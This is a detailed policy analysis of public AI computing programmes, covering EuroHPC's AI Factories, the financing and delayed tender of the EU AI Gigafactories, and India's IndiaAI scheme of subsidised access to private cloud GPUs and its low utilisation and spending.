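The machines under contract will add far more, but EuroHPC rates them in units that make them look faster. MeluXina-AI will have 1,008 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators and an estimated peak of "over 20 Exaflops", or about 20 petaflops per chip, which is NVIDIA's rate for sparse 4-bit numbers. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops is for sparse 8-bit numbers. In that format, MeluXina-AI would reach about 10 exaflops, half the British machine's figure.

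HammerHAI and IT4LIA will use the same generation of chips, so the same rate gives a rough estimate of their size. EuroHPC expects more than 15 exaflops from HammerHAI, which implies about 750 accelerators, and more than 160 exaflops from IT4LIA (EuroHPC JU, 2026), which implies about 8,000. On the index in EuroHPC's gigafactory tender, HammerHAI would equal about 2,600 H100s, MeluXina-AI about 3,500 and IT4LIA about 27,500. IT4LIA would be slightly larger than the smallest gigafactory that the tender allows in its first phase.

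EuroHPC promises that the largest AI Factories will have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each. JUPITER comes close, but the AI Factories scheme did not create it. IT4LIA would have about a third of the promised number, though its newer chips would make up the difference in performance.

The other promise is a fivefold increase in Europe's AI computing capacity. EuroHPC gives no baseline or number format for it, a weakness the British target shares. If the baseline includes JUPITER, which equals roughly 26,000 H100s on the index, the new machines would have to add about 106,000 H100-equivalents to quintuple that machine alone. IT4LIA, MeluXina-AI and HammerHAI together would add about 34,000. LUMI-AI should add considerably more, since EuroHPC expects it to have ten times the AI capacity of the present LUMI, but EuroHPC has not yet published its chip count. The fivefold increase is much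 easier to reach if the baseline predates JUPITER.

Spreading the money over many sites seems to raise the price per accelerator. IT4LIA's budget is about €36,000 per accelerator on the estimate above, and MeluXina-AI's is €79,000. Part of the gap may come from storage and from Luxembourg's decision to split its machine between two sites. But fixed costs add more to the price of each accelerator in a machine with 1,000 of them than in one with 8,000, and HammerHAI, the smallest of the three, also costs more than €70,000 per accelerator. Fewer, larger machines would provide more computing for the money, but the EU has accepted a higher price in return for a local centre and local staff in more countries.

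European ownership has not brought much European hardware either. LUMI-AI will use AMD accelerators, and IT4LIA, MeluXina-AI and HammerHAI will use NVIDIA's. IT4LIA and HammerHAI will each include a smaller inference section with chips from Axelera AI, a Dutch company. The largest European contribution comes from Bull, which builds LUMI-AI, LISA and the Swedish machine. The French state bought Bull in March 2026 at a valuation of up to €404 million, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, and the LUMI-AI contract is worth nearly as much. Bull also supplies LUMI-AI's water cooling and the network that links its processors, both developed in France.

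### The missing private money

Private members of the EuroHPC partnership are supposed to contribute alongside the EU and national governments. Under the earlier programme, they promised €420 million but contributed €18.4 million by the auditors' count, or about 4%.

The next programme started even more slowly. By the end of 2024 EuroHPC had received 0.3% of its €900 million target for 2021–2027, or about €2.7 million, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, which reports on the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). The EU partnerships in the auditors' report, including EuroHPC, had reached 26% of their targets on average. The auditors warned that the shortfall put EuroHPC's aim of "strong cooperation with private partners" at risk.

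The shortfall is partly due to how EuroHPC spends its money. The auditors found that it had not given private members more scope to contribute, as ERA Portal Austria (2025) summarises. The AI Factories did not change this, since the EU and the participating countries split the full cost of each machine. The shortfall had no budgetary consequence. The European Parliament approved the 2024 accounts of all the partnerships by 525 votes to 104 (European Parliament's *Discharge 2024*).

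Researchers who need GPU-hours lose little from the private members' failure to pay, because governments covered the cost of the machines. The failure matters more for the gigafactories, which depend on private investors. But EuroHPC's private members receive little direct return on their contributions, while a gigafactory's investors would own a facility and sell its computing time. The failure is therefore better evidence of EuroHPC's weak record in bringing in companies than of a gigafactory's likely profitability for investors.

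### Research centres with commercial users in mind

EuroHPC describes most of the new machines as "primarily designed to serve startups and SMEs", with the wider research community as additional users. Lemke and Schneider, of the Berlin think tank Interface, doubt that the AI Factories suit startups and SMEs. They studied the 13 sites that EuroHPC had chosen before October 2025. For each site they looked at the size of the computers, the terms of access, the consortium's members and the surrounding region, which they graded with the EU's scoreboard of regional innovation.

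Nine of the 13 AI Factories cover at least five industrial sectors, although most present themselves as specialists. Only HammerHAI focuses entirely on local strengths, which are engineering and manufacturing around Stuttgart's car industry. Later press releases show the same breadth. For example, LUMI's AI Factory names manufacturing, health and communications as its strategic sectors, but it also serves climate research, materials science and language technology.

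A broad list of sectors is a weak criticism, because the same accelerators can train a model for a hospital or a car maker, and a small country with one AI Factory has good reason to keep it open to everyone. The staff do need specialist knowledge, since a start-up that makes medical devices needs advisers who know medical data. Lemke and Schneider's evidence is stronger on this point. Universities and research institutes dominate most of the consortia, and only slightly more than half of the 13 have a partner from the private sector or one whose job is to support companies. Three offer connections to investors or grant programmes, and one pays for proofs of concept.

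Location may also hold the AI Factories back. Five of the 13 are in regions that the EU ranks as leading innovators, four in strong regions and four in moderate or emerging ones. Lemke and Schneider expect firms far from existing AI talent to use the machines less. They also see a gap between AI Factories, which suit prototypes and the adaptation of existing models, and gigafactories, which suit companies that train very large models. A growing company that needs steady capacity every day may find neither suitable and may prefer to pay for a commercial cloud.

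They are more optimistic about research, with good reason. Tilde, a European language technology company, trained an open model with more than 30 billion parameters on LUMI and JUPITER. Swiss researchers trained one with 70 billion on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips that is less than half the size of JUPITER.

Lemke and Schneider analysed consortia and announced services before EuroHPC had contracted any of the six new machines, so their conclusions about commercial use are predictions. They thought the three AI Factories led entirely by research institutions, including Sweden's Mimer, might struggle to attract business. But Mimer had supported more than 200 companies by April 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). That support ranges from data preparation and training to time on a supercomputer, however, and EuroHPC does not state how many of the companies ran a job.

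## The EU's AI Gigafactories: the state as first customer

The EU has reversed the financing model of its AI Factories for the AI Gigafactories. Private consortia will build and run the sites, and governments will be their customers. By early December 2026 the scheme had a legal basis, €1 billion of EU money and several declared bidders, but no winners, because the deadline for bids had moved for all seven sites.

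### How the purchase works

EuroHPC calls its method an "off-take model" and sets out the details in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). It will sign a framework contract with each winning consortium, setting the general terms for six and a half years, and at the same time sign a first order for computing services. The consortium then has up to 18 months to prepare the site. Once the site passes a technical audit, five years of regular payments begin at the prices in the consortium's bid.

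The public buyer's order covers software and support as well as chip time. EuroHPC sorts the services into three layers: managed access to the chips, a ready-made software environment for building models, and hosted models that an organisation can use without AI specialists. The third layer, which EuroHPC considers most relevant to public administrations and small firms, makes up half of the first order at medium sites and 40% at large ones.

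Public jobs will run alongside those of commercial customers. If a government needs one large undivided block of chips, for example to train a very large model, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". Researchers therefore have no firm right to such training runs, although these are the main thing a gigafactory can do that a smaller machine cannot.

The EU pays at most a fixed sum for each site or 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, whichever is lower. This spending covers chips, storage, networks and cooling for the racks, but not the building, electricity or staff. The host country, alone or with others, must pay at least as much as the EU. If it pays the same, public purchases can reach 34% of the equipment bill.

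The EU could have paid a grant up front instead. The regulation that the Council of the EU adopted in January 2026 permits either method, and EuroHPC JU first planned to let each consortium choose. The July 2026 tender offers only the purchase, which is worth less to investors than an up-front grant of the same amount. An investor who needs a 10% return would value €100 million in five yearly instalments at about €76 million on the day the site opens, and about €66 million at signature, 18 months earlier. EuroHPC's first plan would have raised the payments to compensate, but the tender sets ceilings in euros.

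Governments take on a price risk too, because computing tends to get cheaper and a price that a consortium offers in 2026 may look high by 2033. EuroHPC has guarded against this only for a later expansion, by requiring that the price per unit of performance not exceed the original one.

### Seven sites in two sizes

The tender divides the seven sites by size into two parts, or lots, and each site grows in two phases.

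| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | up to €100m | up to €200m | up to €1.0bn |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400m | up to €800m | up to €4.0bn |
| Equipment spending needed to earn the full phase 1 payment | €588m | €1,176m | €5.9bn |
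| Power for computing at full scale | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

The minimums are less demanding than they look. EuroHPC based them on JUPITER, a machine Europe already has, which it counts as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium site in phase 1 only has to match that. At full scale, the minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents could be met with about 10,300 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, fewer than half the number of chips in JUPITER.

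The minimum number of chips also looks too small to use all the money the EU is offering. IT4LIA in Bologna, the AI Factory machine closest in size to a medium site in phase 1, has a budget of roughly €10,500 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the minimum of 25,000 would cost about €264 million, and the EU's 17% share would be €45 million, less than half of the €100 million on offer. Across all seven sites, the EU would spend about €0.4 billion of its €1 billion. IT4LIA's size is an estimate and newer chips may cost more, but consortia would probably have to build two to three times the minimum to earn the full payments. Unless the sites total more than 220,000 H100-equivalents, the EU will spend less than it has set aside.

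The power requirement also suggests larger sites. At the density of NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site, a medium gigafactory with 120 megawatts could hold about 48,000 Rubins, equivalent to nearly 350,000 H100s and more than four times the minimum. A small site remains possible because EuroHPC allows a bidder to propose less power if it can justify doing so. The public can count only on the minimum capacity, though a serious investor has reasons to exceed it.

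The amount of computing time users get depends on the prices in the bids. If the EU and member states spend €2 billion over five years and pay €1 for an H100-equivalent hour, they will get 400 million hours a year. That is more than eight times what Isambard-AI can supply, and about a fifth of what 220,000 H100-equivalents can supply. At €2 an hour, they will get half as much. IT4LIA's budget, spread over five years of continuous running, comes to about €0.24 an hour, excluding electricity, building and staff. The bids will show how much more governments must pay when private firms carry the risks and take a profit.

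### A €30 billion headline and €1 billion of firm EU money

The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, an initiative to raise public and private money for AI. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, gives the initiative's target as €30 billion, with €20 billion from companies and €10 billion from the EU and national governments. The press reported the public share as if it were available. According to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the EU was "offering 10 billion euros" to firms that would build the sites.

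Of the €10 billion in public money, up to €5 billion would come from the EU and at least as much from member states. Only the EU's €1 billion for phase 1 and the matching national money are firm. Together they make about €2 billion, a fifth of the public total and less than 7% of the headline €30 billion. The other €20 billion is private money that is expected but not committed, since no consortium has won a contract yet.

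The €30 billion headline figure is roughly what the 17% limit implies. For the EU to pay out its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend €29.4 billion on computing equipment. After €10 billion of public purchases, private investors would have to cover the remaining €19.4 billion. The €30 billion is therefore the total if all seven sites grow large enough to earn their maximum payment in both phases. Buildings, power and staff would cost extra.

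Phase 2 depends on the EU adopting its 2028–2034 budget, setting up a successor to EuroHPC and approving the spending each year, none of which is guaranteed. EuroHPC calls the remaining €4 billion indicative, and its contracts commit it only to phase 1. Bidders must still submit a binding roadmap to full scale, but the consortium's 12 months to expand begin only when the money becomes available.

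National money for phase 2 may be as hard to find. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (October 2026) reported that Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for phase 1, and that Spain had secured another €50 million for phase 2. To draw the EU's maximum contribution, a large site needs up to €800 million from its host countries in phase 2, and Spain's €50 million would cover about 6% of that. Governments may raise their pledges later, and few would commit so much before they know whether they will host a site. Until they do, bidders have to plan their expansion around money that neither the EU nor the host country has promised.

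### From the announcement to the first opening

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. It proposed the necessary regulation on 15 July 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Rådets forordning om ændring af forordning (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The Council adopted the regulation six months later.

EuroHPC planned to open the tender in "February 2026 or later". Each government that wanted to take part first had to sign a joint procurement agreement and commit its share. The tender was still "upcoming" in mid-June, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), and it opened on 30 July. By then 18 member states had signed the agreement, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria were among the nine that had not.

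The deadline for bids was originally 12 November 2026, but in October it moved to 3 December. On 5 November the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets and submit their financial commitments. At the end of November the deadline for the large sites moved a second time, from 3 to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare. *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a report by the news agency Europa Press carried by El Derecho, cites unnamed sources for this last change.

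Nobody could therefore count the bids on 3 December, and both lots were still open on 5 December. An earlier count would have meant little, because EuroHPC cancelled every draft and submitted bid in its system when it changed the deadlines in November, and bidders had to submit them again.

The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho, and construction is due to start the same year. If EuroHPC signs the contracts for the large sites by the end of March, three months after the new deadline, they must open by the end of September 2028. If evaluating the medium sites also takes three months, they must open by early November 2028.

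A consortium may choose an earlier date, because 18 months is the maximum. EuroHPC expects LUMI-AI to start between 10 and 16 months after its contract. If a large gigafactory took 10 months, it could open in January 2028, nearly three years after the announcement. Only a consortium that already has a suitable building and a power connection is likely to open that early. Further postponements would push these dates back, but EuroHPC cannot postpone for long, because the budget that funds phase 1 ends in 2027.

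The gigafactories are unlikely to reach their promised full scale of 600,000 H100-equivalents before 2029, because new EU money can arrive in 2028 at the earliest and consortia then have up to a year to expand. That total equals about 4% of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026, and its share will be smaller by 2029 because other buyers will have added many more.

### Are companies losing interest?

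In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response to the gigafactories "overwhelming". Thirteen months later the Spanish business newspaper Economía Digital reported, in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), that the deadline was first extended after no offers had been made. This is weak evidence that interest had collapsed, because the deadline was still three weeks away and firms usually submit multi-billion-euro bids in the last days.

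The later extensions have more specific causes. The medium sites had to wait for governments, so their delay is weak evidence about companies. EuroHPC had foreseen the problem, and its earlier plan let a government without a finished budget make a provisional commitment if it confirmed the money six weeks before the deadline. Evidently some governments needed more time. The large sites got extra weeks because bidders needed them, which suggests that at least one consortium wanted to bid but could not finish in time. That is a problem for the timetable but also a sign of interest.

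Companies continued to propose gigafactories in the autumn. On 16 November, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud firms Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton announced a joint bid. Their gigafactory would combine sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a site in Sweden they had not yet chosen. EuroHPC permits such networks if one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own, but it divides the EU's money among the sites in proportion to their size. Spain's consortium for a large site includes Banco Santander, the builder ACS and the telecoms company Telefónica. The Czech broadcasting infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace also plans to bid, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026).

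A public declaration costs much less than a financed bid, though, and some investors are hesitant. Portugal wants to host a gigafactory at the port of Sines, and Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said bureaucracy was the main worry of the German investors watching the project (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)). Their worry is reasonable, because the tender specifications and annexes run to more than 130 pages, and bidders must declare the money they have received from governments outside the EU over the past three years. The rules protect public interests, but each adds weeks for consortia that may have five or more members.

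### Will enough Europeans pay for the computing?

The Commission argues that a guaranteed public customer will attract private capital. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) predicts that joint public funding will reduce investors' risk enough to bring in more than €20 billion. The reasoning is sound in principle, because lenders want to see income before they finance a data centre, and a government that has signed a five-year contract is an unusually reliable payer.

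The difficulty is that the initial guarantee is small. In phase 1, a medium site can count on at most €200 million in purchases from the EU and its host country, or €40 million a year. That is no more than 5% of the cost of a site, which is €4–5 billion or more. Phase 2 would raise the guaranteed purchases to €1 billion, or up to 25% of the cost. The Commission's argument is therefore much stronger for the whole scheme than for the part the EU has funded. An investor who doubts that the next EU budget will pay for phase 2 has to find nearly all the income elsewhere.

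*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, centres on doubts about that income. Bidders must show demand for their capacity, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, and EuroHPC lets them count global companies, including the hyperscalers. Open Future infers that the EU does not expect European demand alone to fill the sites at first. In that case, the firms with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable will probably include the American companies the EU wants to depend on less.

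Open Future's inference about EuroHPC's reasons is plausible, given how the market works. Open Future cites a Commission impact assessment for another law, which found that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster. A gigafactory's investors will have the same incentive. EuroHPC requires bidders who start with a few large customers to present a plan, with dates, for widening their customer base, but the plan will be hard to enforce if European customers do not appear.

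A gigafactory with a hyperscaler as a tenant would still have some value to Europe. The hyperscaler could pay for much of the building and the power connection, which would remain in the EU after its lease ended, and public users would keep the hours that governments had bought. But European start-ups could not use the chips it rented, so the EU's figure of 600,000 H100-equivalents would overstate the computing available to Europeans.

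German AI associations saw this problem before the tender opened. In a March 2026 letter, KI Bundesverband (2026) and the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud provider held a dominant or controlling position. EuroHPC partly agreed. It lets foreign cloud providers take part and buy capacity, but not lead a consortium.

There is little evidence on European demand. The queues for free time on machines such as Isambard-AI don't show how many firms will pay commercial prices. A gigafactory will have to compete on price with the commercial clouds that Lemke and Schneider expected growing companies to prefer, while meeting the EU's conditions on data and control. Some customers, such as hospitals and ministries, may pay extra for these conditions, but it is unknown whether there are enough of them to fill 600,000 H100-equivalents.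 The letters of intent in the bids will be the first real evidence.

Open Future also objects that by building very large sites ahead of demand, the EU steers European AI towards large models. This objection is less convincing, because the same chips can run thousands of small jobs, and EuroHPC is ordering hosted models and development tools as well as training capacity. It would be stronger if the EU had bought time only for very large training runs.

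### American chips

The gigafactories will depend on American hardware, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the tender opened. According to El Derecho, the Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to help future consortia obtain chips, and it presents the letters as part of the recent trade deal between the EU and the United States.

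EuroHPC increased this dependence by writing its award criteria to favour the newest chips. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the rules were pushing consortia towards NVIDIA's most expensive models. Favouring newer chips makes sense because they do more work per unit of electricity and stay useful for longer, but it leaves little room for European chip designers.

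A supplier cannot easily take back chips that are already running in Oulu or Sines, so phase 1 would be fairly safe from a change in US policy. Phase 2 is more exposed because it requires the consortia to buy 380,000 more H100-equivalents while EU funding for them is still uncertain.

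## India: subsidised access to private clouds

The Indian government started with chips that companies already had, whereas the EU's gigafactories depend on companies that have yet to build anything. By March 2026 India's portal for subsidised cloud computing listed 38,231 accelerators, seven times as many as Isambard-AI has. The state owned none of them, and users were running about a fifth of them.

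### How the scheme works

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or $1.1 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. Compute gets ₹4,563 crore, or 44% of the total, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through an agency called IndiaAI.

MeitY invites cloud companies to quote an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the price for that type, and other companies can join only if they match it. The first tender secured more than 18,000 chips, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Successful companies stay on the list of suppliers for 36 months. Every quarter the ministry invites new quotes, which cannot exceed the current price, according to Inc42's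 *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*.

Users apply through a portal run by IndiaAI. After the agency verifies their eligibility, they submit a project proposal with an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run a server with eight chips for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days. The state normally pays up to 40% of the bill, and the user pays the rest directly to the cloud company.

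The companies carry most of the risk because they pay for the chips and earn nothing from the scheme while nobody rents them. Communications Today reported in 2025 that a company can receive work only after it has bought its chips and connected them to the portal.

The state is buying a little hardware of its own. By August 2026 it had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). At the performance per chip used for Isambard-AI, that is roughly 280 chips, less than 1% of the number on the portal. The separate National Supercomputing Mission has installed 40 scientific machines with a combined 68 petaflops, according to IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Isambard-AI alone reached three times that on Linpack.

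### From 10,000 promised chips to 7,418 in use

The mission's original target was 10,000 chips, and the first tender exceeded it. A written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, reported in March 2025 that 14,517 chips were on offer at the lowest prices (*Democratization of AI Infrastructure*, 2025).

Most of these chips were not new. Agrawal (2025), in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*, reported that over 10,000 were already available from Yotta, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and partners of Amazon's cloud business. Companies still had to buy the other 4,000. The government met its target with chips that private firms had bought for their own reasons. Researchers gained valuable, cheaper access to them, but India's total computing capacity grew by much less than the full number of chips.

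The government's press office announced in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (PIB, 2025) that a second tender had added 15,916 chips, bringing the total to 34,333. By June 2025 the companies had installed over 17,300 chips, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

Companies had installed half of the approved chips, but the ministry had approved the second batch only weeks earlier. If all the installed chips were from the first batch, companies had installed 94% of that batch. Two of its ten companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed nothing. Their deadline was 7 August, six months after their letters of intent, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

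The programme depends far more on Yotta than on any other supplier. Mint reported that the company was supplying nearly 17,000 of the 34,333 chips, so about half of the programme's capacity would be at risk if Yotta ran into financial trouble.

In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it had onboarded 38,231 chips (IANS, 2026). On 17 February, during an AI summit in New Delhi, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced another 20,000 "in the coming weeks" (PIB, *India's AI Moment*, 2026). Five months later the portal still listed about 38,000. Outlook Respawn (2026) noted that another publication had counted around 62,000 across the wider programme, and that India was aiming for 100,000 by the end of the year. The higher count may include chips that companies had offered but not yet connected.

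The best evidence of actual use is a letter from IndiaAI to the cloud companies, which the Economic Times reported in early 2026. The last three rows of this table show the letter's figures, as reproduced on the analysis site veda.ng.

| Date | Chips | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 or more | Government target |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered at the lowest tender prices |
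| May 2025 | 34,333 | Approved after two tenders |
| June 2025 | Over 17,300 | Installed |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded |
| Early 2026 | 33,099 | Committed by companies |
| Early 2026 | 12,638 | Assigned to users (38% of committed) |
| Early 2026 | 7,418 | In use (22% of committed) |

The onboarded and committed totals differ by about 5,000 chips, and neither source explains why. Use was 19% of the onboarded total.

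*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a commentary by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, gives a higher figure of 15,114 chips in use in February 2026. That is 38% of the roughly 40,000 chips Takshashila counted on the portal, the same share that the letter gives for assigned chips. The figure therefore probably covers all the chips IndiaAI had allocated, whether or not they were running.

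Even the lowest number, 7,418 chips in use, is more than the total in Britain's Isambard-AI. The chip types differ, but relatively few of India's are weak. In the first tender, 14,376 of the 18,693 chips that companies proposed were NVIDIA H100s or the newer H200s, according to figures in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

The reported total of approved hours is small for the number of chips onboarded. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, ANI reported. All the onboarded chips together could supply that in ten days, and Isambard-AI could supply it in ten weeks. The total must leave out at least some of the companies that train large models, because one of them, Sarvam AI, received about 18 million hours. The average of about 39,000 hours per project therefore reflects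 what ordinary users received. It is equivalent to 55 chips for a month, which is a useful amount for a research group or a small company.

### What ₹65 an hour buys

The government advertises its chips at ₹65 an hour, or about $0.68. *India's AI Moment* claims that more than 38,000 "high-end" chips are available at this price. Vaishnaw was more precise in July 2025, when he told Parliament that ₹65 was the average rate and that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour (Lokmat Times, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2025).

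Both numbers come from the tender. The average lowest bid after the early rounds was about ₹115, and a 40% subsidy reduces that to ₹69. The lowest on-demand bid for an H100 was ₹153, which the same subsidy reduces to ₹92. The table applies the same calculation to the single-chip prices in IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a price guide from early 2026.

| Accelerator | Tender price per hour | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
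|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | ₹35 |
| NVIDIA L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 |
| NVIDIA H200 | ₹140 | ₹84 |
| NVIDIA H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 |
| AMD MI325X | ₹169 | ₹102 |
| NVIDIA B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |

Only the weaker chips cost ₹65 an hour or less on demand, but a user can get a high-end chip for that price by committing for longer. Cyfuture, the lowest bidder for AMD's MI325X, offered it at ₹85.50 an hour for a twelve-month rental, or ₹51 after the subsidy. A start-up that needs H100s for two weeks pays ₹92 an hour for each.

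The newest chip, the B200, is better value than it appears from its price. If it scores about as well on EuroHPC's index as the GB200, a chip of the same generation, its tender price is about ₹94 per H100-equivalent hour, nearly 40% less than the price of an hour on an H100.

Companies bid separately for each size of server, which leads to some odd prices. One H200 costs ₹140 an hour and eight cost ₹1,125, about the same per chip. But four cost ₹1,020, so a user who needs four could get eight for about 10% more.

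The companies fund part of the discount. An official told Business Standard that the tender prices are much lower than prices elsewhere, so companies would have to charge other customers more. Bidders may have accepted thin margins because they expected the portal to bring them a lot of work. If it doesn't, they will have cut their prices for little return.

### The Sarvam deal

The scheme's most prominent customer is Sarvam AI, a start-up the government chose in April 2025 to build an open 120-billion-parameter model for Indian languages and public services. Yotta supplied it with 4,096 H100s for six months. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the state agreed to pay ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* (2025).

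Sarvam's subsidy is exactly 40% of the bill. Running 4,096 chips for six months takes about 17.9 million GPU-hours, so Yotta charged about ₹137 per GPU-hour, close to the one-month tender price of ₹134 for an H100. The subsidy made up 88% of the ₹111.85 crore that Outlook Business reported for the whole scheme at the time.

The central government made the payment through debentures that must convert into shares, which may give it 1–2% of Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* linked the conversion to a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion.

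The size of the stake suggests that the state may have paid more than ₹98.68 crore. At that valuation, 1–2% is worth $15–30 million, but ₹98.68 crore is only about $10 million, or 0.7% of the company. The full bill is about $26 million, or 1.7%, so the stake fits better if the state covered all of it, unless the debentures convert at a discount. Outlook Business quoted a person familiar with the scheme who said that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications, get a "100% subsidy on compute". If so, the state may have paid 40% as the usual subsidy and the rest in exchange for shares, but neither IndiaAI nor Sarvam has published the contract.

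By August 2026 Sarvam had launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the government had announced. Most public compute programmes have less to show for a single grant. Whether the models justify the cost depends on how many people use them, which the government's list of launches does not cover.

### Money promised and money spent

By 9 February 2026, nearly two years into its five-year term, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of its budget. The ministry gave the figure in an annex to a parliamentary answer, which veda.ng summarises.

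The yearly budgets show how the plan shrank. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) lists them:

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget or actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Not listed | ₹19 crore spent |
| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore budgeted after revision |
| 2026–27 | ₹1,000 crore | Year in progress |

If the ministry spends its two most recent budgets in full, it will have used about ₹1,820 crore after three years, or 17.5% of the total. To spend the rest on schedule, it would need nearly ₹4,300 crore in each of the remaining two years, more than four times the current budget.

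A parliamentary committee blamed MeitY for part of this, calling it "a matter of concern" that the ministry had not persuaded the finance ministry to provide enough money, ThePrint reported. But the finance ministry had good reason to hesitate, because MeitY had spent only ₹256 crore by December 2025, about a third of that year's reduced budget, by the committee's figures.

Spending is low partly because use is low, and the state pays only when someone rents a chip. If 7,418 chips ran all year at the average tender price, a 40% subsidy would cost about ₹300 crore. If all 38,231 chips ran continuously, it would cost about ₹1,540 crore a year and use up the compute budget in three years. The small bill is therefore a sign of weak demand more than of the ministry's inability to process payments. Taxpayers also benefit, because they have not paid for the idle chips.

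Subsidy allocations far exceed the cash released. *Number of Our Users*, a page on the IndiaAI portal, listed ₹1,326 crore in total allocations by May 2026. The Takshashila Institution, a think tank, wrote in February that the government had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore, with over 85% going to developers of Indian generative models. The government can't have paid out that much by then, because IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all its activities. Takshashila was probably counting grants that users had not yet drawn on.

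### Why so many chips are idle

According to Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, the Economic Times' report on IndiaAI's letter attributed the underuse to slow deployment, slow allocation and the finances of the companies that use the chips. The letter's figures help to separate these causes. Of the 33,099 committed chips, 20,461 had no user and another 5,220 had a user but were not running.

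Slow deployment was a problem in 2025, when Jio and CtrlS had installed no chips, so some of the 20,461 may never have been available. But the first group's installation deadline passed in August 2025, and in October 2026 a senior official gave Business Standard a different explanation: "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

The Takshashila Institution suspects that bureaucracy is why most chips had no user a year after the portal opened. Under the portal's rules, a user who asks for more than 5,000 hours must apply between the 1st and the 25th of the month and gets an answer by the 10th of the next, a wait of two to six weeks. That is a serious deterrent for a start-up used to renting a cloud server in minutes. Founders also complained to Outlook Respawn of uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some jobs. But the delay alone can hardly explain the unused chips, because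 applications would have built up over the year and the committee would have approved them.

The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that users could spend on any cloud that meets open technical standards, provided they publish their models and data. Vouchers would give users a wider choice of chips and let them start quickly, but the state would still have to decide who should get one, which is the slowest step.

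The users' share of the cost is a stronger explanation. A server with eight H100s costs ₹1,224 an hour, of which the user pays ₹734, or about ₹529,000 ($5,600) for a month of continuous use. A team that needs 64 chips for a month would owe about $45,000, while a British team on Isambard-AI would owe nothing. Even after the 40% discount, the bill is large for an Indian start-up without investors or a university department with a small budget.

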